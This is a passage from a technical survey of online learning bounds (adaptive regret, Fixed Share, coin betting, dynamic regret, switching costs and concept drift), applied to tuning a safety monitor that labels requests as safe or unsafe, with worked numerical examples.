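At each step except the middle one, the lengths at least double until they reach a maximum and then at least halve. If the regret on each piece is proportional to the square root of its length, the total regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\tau}$, because the square roots form two geometric series.

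A revision will usually take effect between the starts of long copies in this grid. If the rule changes in round 5,001, successive copies lasting only 1, 2, 4, 16, 32 and 64 rounds cover the next 119 rounds. A copy that runs for 1,024 rounds then starts in round 5,120. The monitor therefore relearns the new rule several times in those first 119 rounds, which partly explains the constant in front of $\sqrt{\tau}$.

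To combine the copies, the algorithm gives the copy for an interval of length $L$ its own learning rate, $\eta = 1/\sqrt{L}$, with a maximum of $1/2$. The copy's starting weight is $\eta$. In each later round, the algorithm multiplies the weight by $1 + \eta d$, where $d$ is the monitor's loss minus the copy's loss in the round before. Copies for short intervals thus gain and lose influence quickly, while copies for long ones react less to a single error. With exponential weights as the base algorithm, regret on every interval of length $\tau$ is of order

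$$\left(\sqrt{\log N} + \log T\right)\sqrt{\tau}.$$

For a fixed number of experts, this is order $\sqrt{\tau}\log T$.

*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2016) reduces the regret added by combining the copies to order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$. It keeps the geometric intervals but changes how the copies are weighted. In effect, each copy has a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets in every round that the copy will have a lower loss than the monitor. The gambler stakes a fraction of the money roughly equal to the copy's average advantage so far. The monitor weights the copies according to these stakes. This keeps the gamblers' combined wealth from growing, with each gambler's wealth counted in proportion to the copy's initial weight. No gambler can then become very rich, so no copy can beat the monitor by much. The method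 has no learning rate to set and doesn't require $T$ in advance.

The table shows the regret that comes from combining the copies, leaving out the regret of the base algorithm.

| Method | Order of regret on an interval of length $\tau$ | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Leading History, all copies kept | $\sqrt{T \log T}$ | $T$ |
| Follow the Leading History, with deletions | $\sqrt{T \log T}\,\log \tau$ | $\log T$ |
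| Geometric intervals, Daniely and colleagues | $\sqrt{\tau}\,\log T$ | $\log T$ |
| Geometric intervals with coin betting, Jun and colleagues | $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$ | $\log T$ |

The constants determine how long an interval must be before a bound is informative. With 100 experts and 4.12 million rounds, the bound of Daniely and colleagues comes to about $920\sqrt{\tau}$, which is less than $\tau$ only for intervals longer than 85 days. With the same numbers, the coin-betting analysis gives about $53\sqrt{\tau}$, which is informative after about 2,800 replies, or less than seven hours. For the week after a revision, the coin-betting bound still allows about 14,000 extra mistakes, or one for every five replies.

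The order of growth, at least, cannot be improved. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (Daniely and Mansour, 2019) proves that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{\tau \log(NT)}$ on some interval. Intuitively, a long run contains so many intervals that some expert is bound to have an unusually lucky streak in one of them. More recently, *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends interval guarantees to a setting where the comparator can move within the interval and the learner is penalized for changing its decisions.

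All these methods have to score every copy in every round. A correct label makes that possible because it shows what each copy's loss would have been. Daniely and colleagues prove that no strongly adaptive algorithm exists if the learner observes only the loss of the option it chose. Even if one of two options had been better for months, the learner would have to retry the other in every short interval in case it had improved, and the losses from these trials would add up.

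### From intervals to tracking

A guarantee on every interval gives a tracking bound in two lines. Suppose that regret on every interval of length $\tau$ is at most $B\sqrt{\tau}$. A comparator with $k$ switches divides the run into $k+1$ segments with lengths $\tau_0, \dots, \tau_k$ that add up to $T$, and it follows a single expert in each. The monitor's tracking regret is at most the sum of its regrets on the segments, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

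$$R_T(k) \;\le\; B \sum_{j=0}^{k} \sqrt{\tau_j} \;\le\; B \sqrt{(k+1) \sum_{j=0}^{k} \tau_j} \;=\; B\sqrt{(k+1)\,T}.$$

(Daniely and colleagues, who prove this result in a more general form, have $k$ in place of $k+1$. That can't be right for $k = 0$, since it would make static regret zero.)

With coin betting, $B$ is of order $\sqrt{\log(NT)}$, so the tracking bound matches that of a well-tuned Fixed Share up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't use $k$, so the operator doesn't have to guess how often the policy will change, and the bound holds for every $k$ at once. According to Jun and colleagues, the standard bound for Fixed Share grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$ if the operator doesn't know $k$ in advance.

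The proof relies on a bound that is smaller on shorter intervals. If regret were only guaranteed to be at most $B\sqrt{T}$ on every interval, adding up the segments would give $(k+1)B\sqrt{T}$. For 99 switches, this is ten times $B\sqrt{100\,T}$.

### Restarts and sleeping experts both lead to Fixed Share

Restarting is one way to get low adaptive regret. Another is to use *sleeping experts*, which make predictions only in some rounds. For each expert $i$ and each round $t$, we define a virtual expert that sleeps until round $t$ and copies expert $i$ from then on. Doing well against this virtual expert means doing well against expert $i$ on an interval that starts in round $t$. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) showed that both approaches produce Fixed Share with a switching rate that can vary over time.

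With sleeping experts, all the awake virtual experts that copy expert $i$ have the same loss, so the monitor can merge their weights into one. In each round, a new virtual expert wakes up for each real expert and adds a small amount to that expert's merged weight, which has the same effect as the share update.

Restarting works in a similar way. Take Follow the Leading History with exponential weights as the base algorithm, and keep every copy. In round $t$, the new copy receives a fraction $1/t$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $N$ experts. Each expert gets back $1/N$ of what it contributed, so the procedure is Fixed Share with switching rate

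$$\alpha_t = \frac{N-1}{N\,t}.$$

The version that seemed to need $T$ copies therefore needs only $N$ weights. This shortcut requires a fixed, finite pool. If the base algorithm is a classifier that adjusts its own parameters, copies started at different times will make different predictions, and the monitor has to run them separately.

These results are for *mix loss*, $-\ln \sum_i w_i e^{-\ell_i}$, where $w_i$ is the weight of expert $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss. Log loss is a special case. Adamskiy and colleagues calculated Fixed Share's largest possible regret on each interval exactly. In the worst case, the interval's best expert makes an infinitely bad prediction just before the interval begins, which leaves it with only the weight it receives from the share update, $\alpha/(N-1)$. From then on it is perfect and every other expert is infinitely bad, so it holds a fraction $1-\alpha$ of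 the weight in each later round. For a constant $\alpha$ and an interval of $\tau$ rounds that starts after round 1, the regret is

$$C_\tau = \ln(N-1) - \ln\alpha - (\tau - 1)\ln(1-\alpha).$$

With 100 experts, $\alpha = 0.0004$ and 1,000 rounds, this is 12.8. Adding up the worst cases for the $k+1$ segments gives exactly the quantity $C$ in Fixed Share's tracking bound. Fixed Share can follow a changing sequence of experts because it does well against every expert on every interval.

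Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, some version of Fixed Share has worst-case regret at least as low on every interval. If the switching rates are at most $(N-1)/N$, no algorithm can improve on Fixed Share's guarantee on one interval without having a worse guarantee on another.

The proof starts with intervals of a single round. To keep its regret in round $t$ below some number $\varphi_t$, an algorithm must give every expert a weight of at least $e^{-\varphi_t}$, in case that expert is the only one to predict well. That leaves at most $1-(N-1)e^{-\varphi_t}$ for the expert that has been best so far, so the algorithm loses a little in every round where this expert stays the best. Fixed Share with $\alpha_t = (N-1)e^{-\varphi_t}$ makes exactly this trade. Giving up the guarantees for early intervals, such as a monitor's first months, can improve the later bounds by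 at most a constant.

The optimality result concerns worst cases under mix loss, so another algorithm may do better on a particular sequence of labels. The upper bounds also hold for all mixable losses, but Adamskiy and colleagues left open whether the lower bounds do.

To handle wrong labels, the monitor also needs a learning rate, and no single rate suits every interval. By the same argument as for the tracking bound, Fixed Share's regret on an interval of $\tau$ rounds is at most $C_\tau/\eta + \eta\tau/8$. In the example with four revisions in 4.12 million rounds, the best rate for the whole run is about 0.013. With that rate, the monitor makes at most about 1,570 more mistakes than the best expert in the week after a revision, or 2.2 per hundred replies. The tracking bound alone would allow 13,000. A rate of 0.046 would reduce the bound for the week to about 805 but raise the bound for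 the whole run from 13,000 to about 25,500.

Geometric intervals avoid this choice because the copies for different lengths can react at different speeds. But the coin-betting bound for the same week was about 14,000, nine times the figure for Fixed Share. In this example, an operator who can estimate $k$ and $T$ reasonably well gets a stronger guarantee from Fixed Share, though coin betting has the advantage of not needing either value.

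## Dynamic regret: guarantees against a moving target

A list of experts suits a monitor that chooses among a few written rules or trained classifiers. Many monitors also have numbers to adjust, such as a threshold on a risk score or the weights of a *reward model*, which scores replies by how well they meet a standard. A list still works for a single threshold, since 100 evenly spaced values cover the range closely. But 20 weights with 100 possible values each would need $10^{40}$ experts, and a large reward model has billions of weights.

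Let $w_t$ be the monitor's parameters in round $t$, and let $f_t(w)$ be the loss that parameters $w$ would have in that round. *Dynamic regret* compares the monitor with an arbitrary sequence of comparators $u_1, \dots, u_T$, one for each round:

$$R_T(u_1, \dots, u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, f_t(w_t) - f_t(u_t) \,\right].$$

Dynamic regret equals static regret when all the comparators are the same. No learner can guarantee low regret against every comparator sequence, so the bounds grow with the path length $P_T$, the total distance the comparator moves.

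### A loss for near misses

Suppose the monitor flags every request whose risk score $s_t$ is at or above the threshold $w_t$. A loss of 1 for each wrong label doesn't indicate how far to move the threshold, because the loss stays the same until the threshold crosses the score. A convex alternative is a loss of 0 for a right label and $|w_t - s_t|$ for a wrong one, which has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value.

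Some papers use the parameters with the lowest loss in each round as the comparator. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this restricted form of dynamic regret from the general one. The restricted form works poorly when some labels are wrong. Suppose the correct threshold is always 0.5, scores are evenly spread, and 3 per cent of 10,000 labels are wrong. When someone labels a request with a score of 0.9 as safe, the restricted comparator has to move to 0.9 and later return, and its path length over the whole run is more than 100. In the general form, the comparator can stay at 0.5, which gives a path length of zero and a total loss of about 75.

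### Online gradient descent

*Online gradient descent* moves the parameters a short way against the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi\left(w_t - \eta g_t\right).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far each step moves the parameters, and $\Pi$ moves them back to the nearest allowed point if the step leaves the domain. The monitor lowers the threshold by $\eta$ after it misses an unsafe request, raises it by $\eta$ after it flags a safe one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

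The proof tracks the squared distance between the monitor and the comparator. Moving back into the domain never increases this distance, so

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2 \le \lVert w_t - u_t \rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - u_t) + \eta^2 \lVert g_t \rVert^2.$$

Because the loss is convex, the regret in round $t$ is at most $g_t \cdot (w_t - u_t)$. If no gradient is longer than $G$, rearranging gives

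$$f_t(w_t) - f_t(u_t) \le \frac{\lVert w_t - u_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

If the comparator never moved, adding up the rounds would cancel all the distances except the first and last. When it moves from $u_{t-1}$ to $u_t$, a difference of $\lVert w_t - u_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_t - u_{t-1} \rVert^2$ remains. In a domain of diameter $D$, this is at most $2D \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$. The sum over all rounds is therefore

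$$R_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{D P_T}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T G^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the regret from finding the comparator, the second is the regret from following it, and the third is the regret from reacting to every error. The best step size is $\eta = \sqrt{(D^2 + 2DP_T)/(TG^2)}$, which gives $R_T \le G\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP_T)}$.

For a threshold between 0 and 1, $D = G = 1$. If the correct threshold moves by 0.1 five times in 10,000 rounds, then $P_T = 0.5$ and the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 2} \approx 141$, with a step size of 0.014. If the threshold never moves, the bound is 100. A single move of 0.5, or 5,000 moves of 0.0001, would give the same bound of 141.

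### From distance to mistakes

The 141 is a sum of distances, not a count of wrong labels, so a monitor could mislabel thousands of requests with scores very close to the threshold and still satisfy the bound.

For the regret bound to limit the number of mistakes, every wrong label must have a loss of at least 1. One way to ensure this is to add a margin $m$, so that the loss is zero for scores at least $m$ from the threshold on the correct side, rises linearly to 1 at the threshold, and keeps rising at the same rate on the wrong side. The slope is $1/m$, so the regret bound becomes $141/m$. If scores are evenly spread, the comparator also loses about $mT$ on requests within the margin. The sum of these two terms is smallest at $m \approx 0.12$, which guarantees at most about 2,380 mistakes in 10,000 requests.

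Fixed Share does much better here. With a list of 100 thresholds, its tracking bound for five switches is 594. The nearest threshold on the list mislabels at most another 50 requests, so the monitor's expected number of mistakes is at most about 645.

Gradient descent may perform far better than its guarantee. With correct labels and evenly spread scores, a threshold with a step of 0.014 makes about seven errors while catching up with each 0.1 move of its target. It then steps back and forth across the target, which adds at most about 70 errors over the whole run, for a total of about 105.

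The method is more useful when there are many parameters, since their number affects the bound only through $D$ and $G$. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the usual logistic loss is convex if the operator trains only the final layer of weights. Retraining the whole network makes the loss non-convex, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Ader: many step sizes at once

The best step size depends on $P_T$, which the operator doesn't know. According to *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026), Zinkevich's original 2003 analysis gave a bound of order $P_T\sqrt{T}$, and later work improved it to $\sqrt{P_T T}$ for operators who know $P_T$.

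*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) removed the need to know $P_T$. Its algorithm, Ader, runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combines them with exponential weights. The path can't be longer than $DT$, so the best step size lies between $D/(G\sqrt{T})$ and about $\sqrt{2T}$ times that value. For the threshold and 10,000 rounds, nine copies cover this range, with step sizes doubling from 0.01 to 2.56. An improved version of Ader gives every copy the gradient at the combined parameters, so the monitor computes only one gradient per round.

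At least one copy has a step size close to the best. Combining nine copies with equal starting weights adds at most $GD\sqrt{(T/2)\ln 9} \approx 105$ to that copy's bound. The table compares the resulting bounds for the threshold.

| Path length | Best step size, $P_T$ known | Step size 0.01 | Nine copies, $P_T$ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 150 | 255 |
| 5 | 332 | 600 | 442 |
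| 50 | 1,005 | 5,100 | 1,136 |

An operator would do better with a single small step size if the rule hardly moves. Running the copies becomes worthwhile once the comparator's total movement reaches a few times the width of the range.

Ader's dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, and the same paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this order. If a coin flip in each round decides which end of the domain has the lower loss, the learner can't predict which end to choose. But when the run is divided into $n$ equal segments, one end finishes each segment ahead by an amount of order $\sqrt{T/n}$. A comparator that picks that end in each segment beats the learner by order $\sqrt{nT}$ in total, and its path length is at most $D(n-1)$.

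Another approach is to use strongly adaptive learners. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) bounds their dynamic regret in terms of adaptive regret and the total change in the loss functions.

Ader still needs $D$ and $G$ as inputs, but the weights of a reward model have no natural limit. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for both values when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the parameters. The logistic loss is smooth, but the threshold loss isn't, because its slope jumps at the request's score. The leading term of the paper's bound is $\sqrt{(M^2 + MP_T)V_T}$, where $M$ is the largest norm of any comparator. $V_T$ replaces $T$ and is the sum of the squared changes in the loss gradient from one round to the next, measured at the comparator. This sum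 is small when the comparator fits nearly every label, because its gradient then stays close to zero.

### Mixtures of experts

Fixed Share also has continuous parameters, namely its $N$ weights, which add up to 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this in their 2012 paper to extend its guarantee to comparators that are mixtures, such as 70 per cent rule A and 30 per cent rule B. They measure the comparator's movement by the total weight that changes hands. If $q_{i,t}$ is the comparator's weight on expert $i$ in round $t$, this is

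$$m = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |q_{i,t} - q_{i,t-1}|.$$

A complete switch from A to B adds 1 to $m$, so for comparators that always follow a single expert, $m$ equals the number of switches $k$. For the version of Fixed Share that divides the shared weight among all $N$ experts, the bound is

$$R_T \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln N + m \ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right) + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

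The labelling team moves to new guidelines a tenth at a time over ten days. A comparator that follows the team changes ten times, but the changes add up to one complete switch, so $m = 1$. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 312, the same as for one abrupt switch. Ten complete switches would raise it to about 805.

How much this helps depends on the loss. If the loss is the probability of a wrong label, a mixture never does better in a round than the better of its members, so the comparator does at least as well by switching once, halfway through. Under squared error, a mixture can do better than both members. On day five, half the labels follow A and half follow B. Where the two rules disagree, each has an average squared error of 0.5, while an even mixture predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. The guarantee extends to convex losses like this one, with a constant that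 depends on the slope of the loss.

One could also run gradient descent on the $N$ weights, but its regret bound grows with $\sqrt{N}$, while Fixed Share's grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. For one switch among 100 experts, gradient descent's bound is about 1,225, compared with 312 for Fixed Share.

### A faster rate for exp-concave losses

For exp-concave losses, such as squared error and the logistic loss on a bounded domain, Baby and Wang improved the order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ to $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of parameters $d$. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the dependence on $d$. Its bound, also up to logarithmic factors, is $d$ plus the smallest of $(d\,T\,P_T^2)^{1/3}$, $\sqrt{TP_T}$ and $T$. The paper states a matching lower bound when $T$ is at least of order $d^2$. The learner doesn't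 need $P_T$ as an input, but it does need the diameter, the gradient limit and the degree of exp-concavity.

With one parameter, 10,000 rounds and a path of 0.5, the new order is about 15, compared with 122 for $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, though constants and logarithms could change both figures considerably. The gain can disappear when there are many parameters. With 1,000 weights, a million comparisons and the same path, the new order is about 1,630 and the old one about 1,220. After 100 million comparisons, the new order is lower again, at about 3,900 against 12,200.

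An automated research system that uses the language model GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on this paper. Li and colleagues reviewed and approved the mathematical claims and take responsibility for them, but don't plan to submit the paper to a journal or conference. The exact dependence on $d$ is therefore less certain than the dependence on $T$ and $P_T$, which comes from earlier research.

### When every update has a price

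Gradient descent adjusts the monitor after each error, but the bounds so far don't account for the work these adjustments require. In practice, a team may have to rerun its safety tests before deploying a new version.

The simplest movement penalty is proportional to the distance the parameters move. Gradient descent moves at most $\eta G$ per round, so a penalty of 1 per unit of distance adds at most $\eta G T$ to its regret bound. With the best step size, the bound becomes $\sqrt{T(G^2 + 2G)(D^2 + 2DP_T)}$. For the threshold that moves five times, the penalty raises the bound from 141 to 245.

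Four papers from 2026 bound the sum of dynamic regret and the learner's charges for moving. Zhang, He and colleagues extend Ader to distance charges, while Qiu and colleagues and Jacobsen and colleagues let the charge per unit of distance, $\lambda_t$, vary over time. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs*, study a fixed charge for any change, however small. All four assume that losses are convex with slopes of at most $G$ and that only the learner is charged for moving. The table lists their other assumptions and the order of each bound, omitting logarithmic factors.

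| Paper | Charge | Further assumptions | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Distance moved | Domain of diameter $D$ | $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ |
| Qiu and colleagues | $\lambda_t$ times the distance | No limit on the domain; learner sees $\lambda_{t+1}$ after round $t$ and has an upper limit on $G + \lambda_t$ | $\sqrt{(M^2 + MP_T)(T + \sum_t \lambda_t)}$ |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | $\lambda_t$ times the distance | Domain of diameter $D$; learner sees $\lambda_{t+1}$ after round $t$ and has an upper limit on $\lambda_t$ | On every interval, $\sqrt{(D^2 + DP)\sum_t (\lVert g_t \rVert^2 + \lambda_t \lVert g_t \rVert)}$ |
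| Mhaisen and Iosifidis | $\lambda_t$ for any change | Domain of diameter $D$; smooth, twice differentiable losses between 0 and a fixed maximum; known upper limit on $\lambda_t$ | In expectation, $\min\{\sqrt{T(k+1)},\; T^{2/3}(P_T+1)^{1/3}\}$ |

In the third row, $P$ is the comparator's path within the interval, and the sum covers only the rounds of that interval.

To adapt Ader, Zhang and colleagues needed only to add each copy's own movement to its loss when updating the weights. Their bound has explicit constants and comes to about 933 for the threshold that moves five times. More than half of this comes from combining the copies. They also analyse a learner that receives the loss before it chooses its parameters. That learner doesn't need a limit on the gradients, but a monitor would need the correct label in advance to use it.

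The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues makes smaller updates when the next movement carries a larger penalty. This could suit a team whose reviewers are sometimes busy, provided it knows the next round's penalty in time. In the bound of Jacobsen and colleagues, a round with a zero gradient adds nothing to the sum, and the threshold loss has a zero gradient whenever the label is right. So if the monitor errs in 200 of 10,000 rounds and $\lambda_t = 1$, the sum is at most 400 instead of 20,000.

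Rerunning a test suite takes about as long after a small adjustment as after a large one, so a fixed penalty for each change describes revalidation better than a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Mhaisen and Iosifidis give model redeployment as an example of a fixed penalty. Their algorithm combines learners that restart at different intervals (every round, every 2 rounds, every 4, every 8 and so on), each of which produces a probability distribution over parameters. The monitor draws its parameters from a mixture of these distributions. When the mixture changes slightly, the monitor keeps its old parameters with the highest probability that still leaves its choice distributed according to the new mixture. It can therefore adjust its probabilities in every round while rarely changing the parameters it deploys.

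The monitor needs several restart periods. If the existing randomised method for fixed charges never restarts, its regret is proportional to $T$ after a single switch. With any one fixed period, its regret against $k$ switches can be as large as order $T^{2/3}k^{1/3}/\log T$.

A slowly moving rule is harder to track under fixed charges. If the correct threshold rises gradually from 0 to 1 over 10,000 rounds, the comparator changes in practically every round, so the bound in terms of $k$ is useless. The bound in terms of $P_T$ is of order 585, compared with 141 without fixed charges. Mhaisen and Iosifidis leave open whether any algorithm can achieve $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ with fixed charges.

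An operator could instead collect labels and run gradient descent once every $B$ requests. For the threshold that moves five times, this multiplies the regret bound of 141 by about $\sqrt{B}$ and adds at most $B/2$ for moves that happen within a batch. Revalidation adds another $\lambda T/B$. If $\lambda = 1$, each revalidation counts only as much as one request for which the threshold is off by its entire range. The best batch then has about 27 requests, and the total is about 1,120. If $\lambda = 100$, the best batch has about 530 requests and the total is about 5,400, over half the largest loss possible in 10,000 rounds. The guarantee is therefore weak when $\lambda$ is large, unless the run is much longer.

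### Drifting preferences

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) analyses dynamic regret when the preferences behind these choices drift. In the ATLAS system, several large language models help to train a small one directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the analysis assumes a hidden scoring function that serves the same purpose.

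In round $t$, reply $y$ to prompt $x$ has the score $u_t(x,y) = \theta_t \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta_t$ is a list of weights that can change. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$ follows the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_t(x,y) - u_t(x,y'))}}.$$

The path length of the true weights is at most $V_T$, and the learner knows this limit in advance. It estimates the weights from the latest $W = T^{\kappa}$ comparisons, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Its regret is the difference in score between the best replies under the current weights and the replies it chooses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is of order

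$$T^{\kappa} V_T + T^{1-\kappa/2}\sqrt{\log(T/\delta)} + T^{1-\kappa} + V_T.$$

The first term is the regret from using comparisons that reflect outdated preferences, and it grows with the window. The second is the regret from estimating the weights from few comparisons, and it shrinks as the window grows. Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms balance when the window is $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ comparisons long, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$. For 10,000 rounds and $V_T = 1$, both expressions are about 464.

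The proof also needs the comparisons in every window to cover all the features, and it assumes that the best reply always beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin $\gamma$. The margin assumption rules out much of what one would call drift, because a standard that gradually comes to favour a different reply must pass through a near tie. The best reply can change only if the weights jump by at least $\gamma/(2\phi_{\max})$ in a single round, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest norm of the features. The theorem therefore covers abrupt revisions of a standard and small shifts that leave every best reply in place.

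Jeon and colleagues call the analysis "intentionally stylized" and say it is not an end-to-end guarantee for fine-tuning a language model. It is meant to isolate one mechanism. ATLAS trains its small model relative to a reference model, and the theorem suggests that under drift an outdated reference can cause regret proportional to $T$, while regular replacement avoids this. The theorem leaves out three steps of the real system, which replaces the reference only when a candidate passes a test, chooses among a few saved versions, and estimates how far each has moved from the old reference.

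The experiments offer little support for the mechanism in the setting closest to the theorem, a decision task with drifting parameters. In that task, replacing the reference model without help from the larger models gave an average score of −0.5023, the same as keeping it fixed. The full system scored −0.4993. Replacement helped more in the other three tasks, which involved solving an equation, planning routes and packing bins. In all four tasks, programs generated the preferences by scoring the results, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when people change their minds.

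## Gradual drift with random examples: windows and change detection

The bounds for tracking and dynamic regret hold even if an attacker chooses every request, but this generality makes them loose when the criterion keeps shifting slightly. If the requests are random instead, a monitor that learns only from its most recent examples has a direct bound on its error rate.

In the *drift-rate model*, requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, every label is correct, and successive rules disagree on a random request with probability at most $\Delta$. The rules may change in any way within this limit, but the changes can't depend on which requests arrive.

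The bounds depend on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the set of candidate rules, the largest number of requests that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a risk score have $d = 1$, and linear classifiers with 20 weights have $d = 20$. Thresholds on a continuous score are among the easiest rules to learn from random examples, but they have no finite mistake bound when an adversary chooses the requests, even if the rule is fixed.

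### How many examples to keep

Suppose the monitor looks at the last $m$ examples and adopts the rule that disagrees with the fewest of their labels. The window must be long enough to identify a good rule but short enough that its labels are not out of date.

To see how many examples are enough, suppose the criterion doesn't move. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests agrees with all $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $N$ candidate rules, the probability that any rule with error at least $\varepsilon$ agrees with all the examples is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is small once $\varepsilon$ is somewhat larger than $(\ln N)/m$. For an infinite set of rules with VC dimension $d$, $d$ times a logarithm replaces $\ln N$, so the estimation error is about $d/m$, ignoring the logarithm.

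Now let the criterion drift. A label from $i$ rounds ago contradicts the current rule with probability at most $i\Delta$. Averaged over the window, this is about $m\Delta/2$, so out-of-date labels add an error of order $m\Delta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

$$\frac{d}{m} + m\Delta,$$

which is smallest at $m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$. Both terms then equal $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. The table shows the result for $d = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$.

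| Window $m$ | Estimation error $d/m$ | Staleness error $m\Delta$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,414 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 10.2% |

The best window has about 1,400 examples, and the error is of order 1.4 per cent. A moderate mistake in estimating $\Delta$ does little harm. If the operator's estimate is four times too high, the window is half as long as it should be, and the sum rises by a quarter. If it is 100 times too high, the sum is about five times as large.

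A drift rate of 0.00001 is fast for a busy monitor. At 10,000 requests a day, the correct labels of up to 10 per cent of requests could change every day. If the same change took a year, $\Delta$ would be about $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The best window would then cover 27,000 requests, or just under three days, and the error would be of order 0.07 per cent.

These error rates are averages over ordinary traffic. An attacker who finds the requests that the monitor gets wrong can send only those, and the model's guarantee then does not bound the monitor's error rate.

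### Why the mistakes keep accumulating

An error rate of $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ per round adds up to about $T\sqrt{d\Delta}$ mistakes over $T$ rounds. In the running example of 4.12 million replies, with $d = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, that is about 58,000 mistakes. With five abrupt changes and 1,024 rules, restarted halving made at most 65 mistakes however long the run was. Its learner could finish learning each new rule, but a drifting rule keeps changing while the learner is still learning it. Roughly every $\sqrt{d/\Delta}$ rounds, the rule changes enough to cause another $d$ mistakes.

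No algorithm can avoid this in general. Suppose a policy has $d$ clauses, each with its own threshold and an equal share of the traffic. If each threshold can move across a fraction $\Delta/d$ of all requests per round, it can sweep across a fraction $m\Delta/d$ in $m$ rounds. About $m^2\Delta/d$ of the $m$ requests then fall in the region swept by a given threshold, which is only one request when $m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$. The learner therefore has almost no evidence about which thresholds have moved recently. The $d$ uncertain regions together contain a fraction $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ of the traffic.

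Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, asked how fast a rule can drift while the error stays below some $\varepsilon$. Their general algorithm tolerates a drift rate of order $\varepsilon^2/(d \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon})$. They also proved that no algorithm can tolerate more than order $\varepsilon^2/d$ for halfspaces or for rules that flag everything inside a box. Setting the drift rate $\Delta$ equal to $\varepsilon^2/d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ again. For example, to keep the error near 1 per cent with $d = 20$, successive rules may disagree on about one request in 200,000.

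Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take exponential time. *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) gives an efficient method for many sets of rules, but that method tolerates less drift by a factor of $d$.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, credit later work by Long with removing the logarithm from the general result. Their own method removes most of the extra error of efficient methods in the special case of linear classifiers through the origin with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For $d = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, earlier efficient methods had error rates of order 6 and 12 per cent, while theirs has an error rate of order 1.4 per cent, ignoring logarithmic factors. Real requests, once converted into lists of features, are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

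The same algorithm also handles occasional jumps to an entirely different rule. Each jump adds mistakes of order $\sqrt{d/\Delta}$, roughly the window length, so completely replacing the policy four times would add about 5,700 mistakes.

### When nobody knows the drift rate

A single $\Delta$ describes most policies badly. If a policy changes only once in a year, in a revision that alters 1 per cent of labels, then $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ is 45 per cent. Hanneke and colleagues therefore let each round have its own limit, $\Delta_t$, and gave an algorithm that doesn't need these limits as input.

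The idea comes from counting the out-of-date labels in the best window. With a constant drift rate $\Delta$, the expected number in a window of $m$ examples is at most about $m^2\Delta/2$. At the best length, $m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$, this bound equals $d/2$, so for $d = 20$ it is ten labels whether the drift is fast or slow. The monitor can therefore keep lengthening its window until every rule makes more than about $d$ mistakes on the labels.

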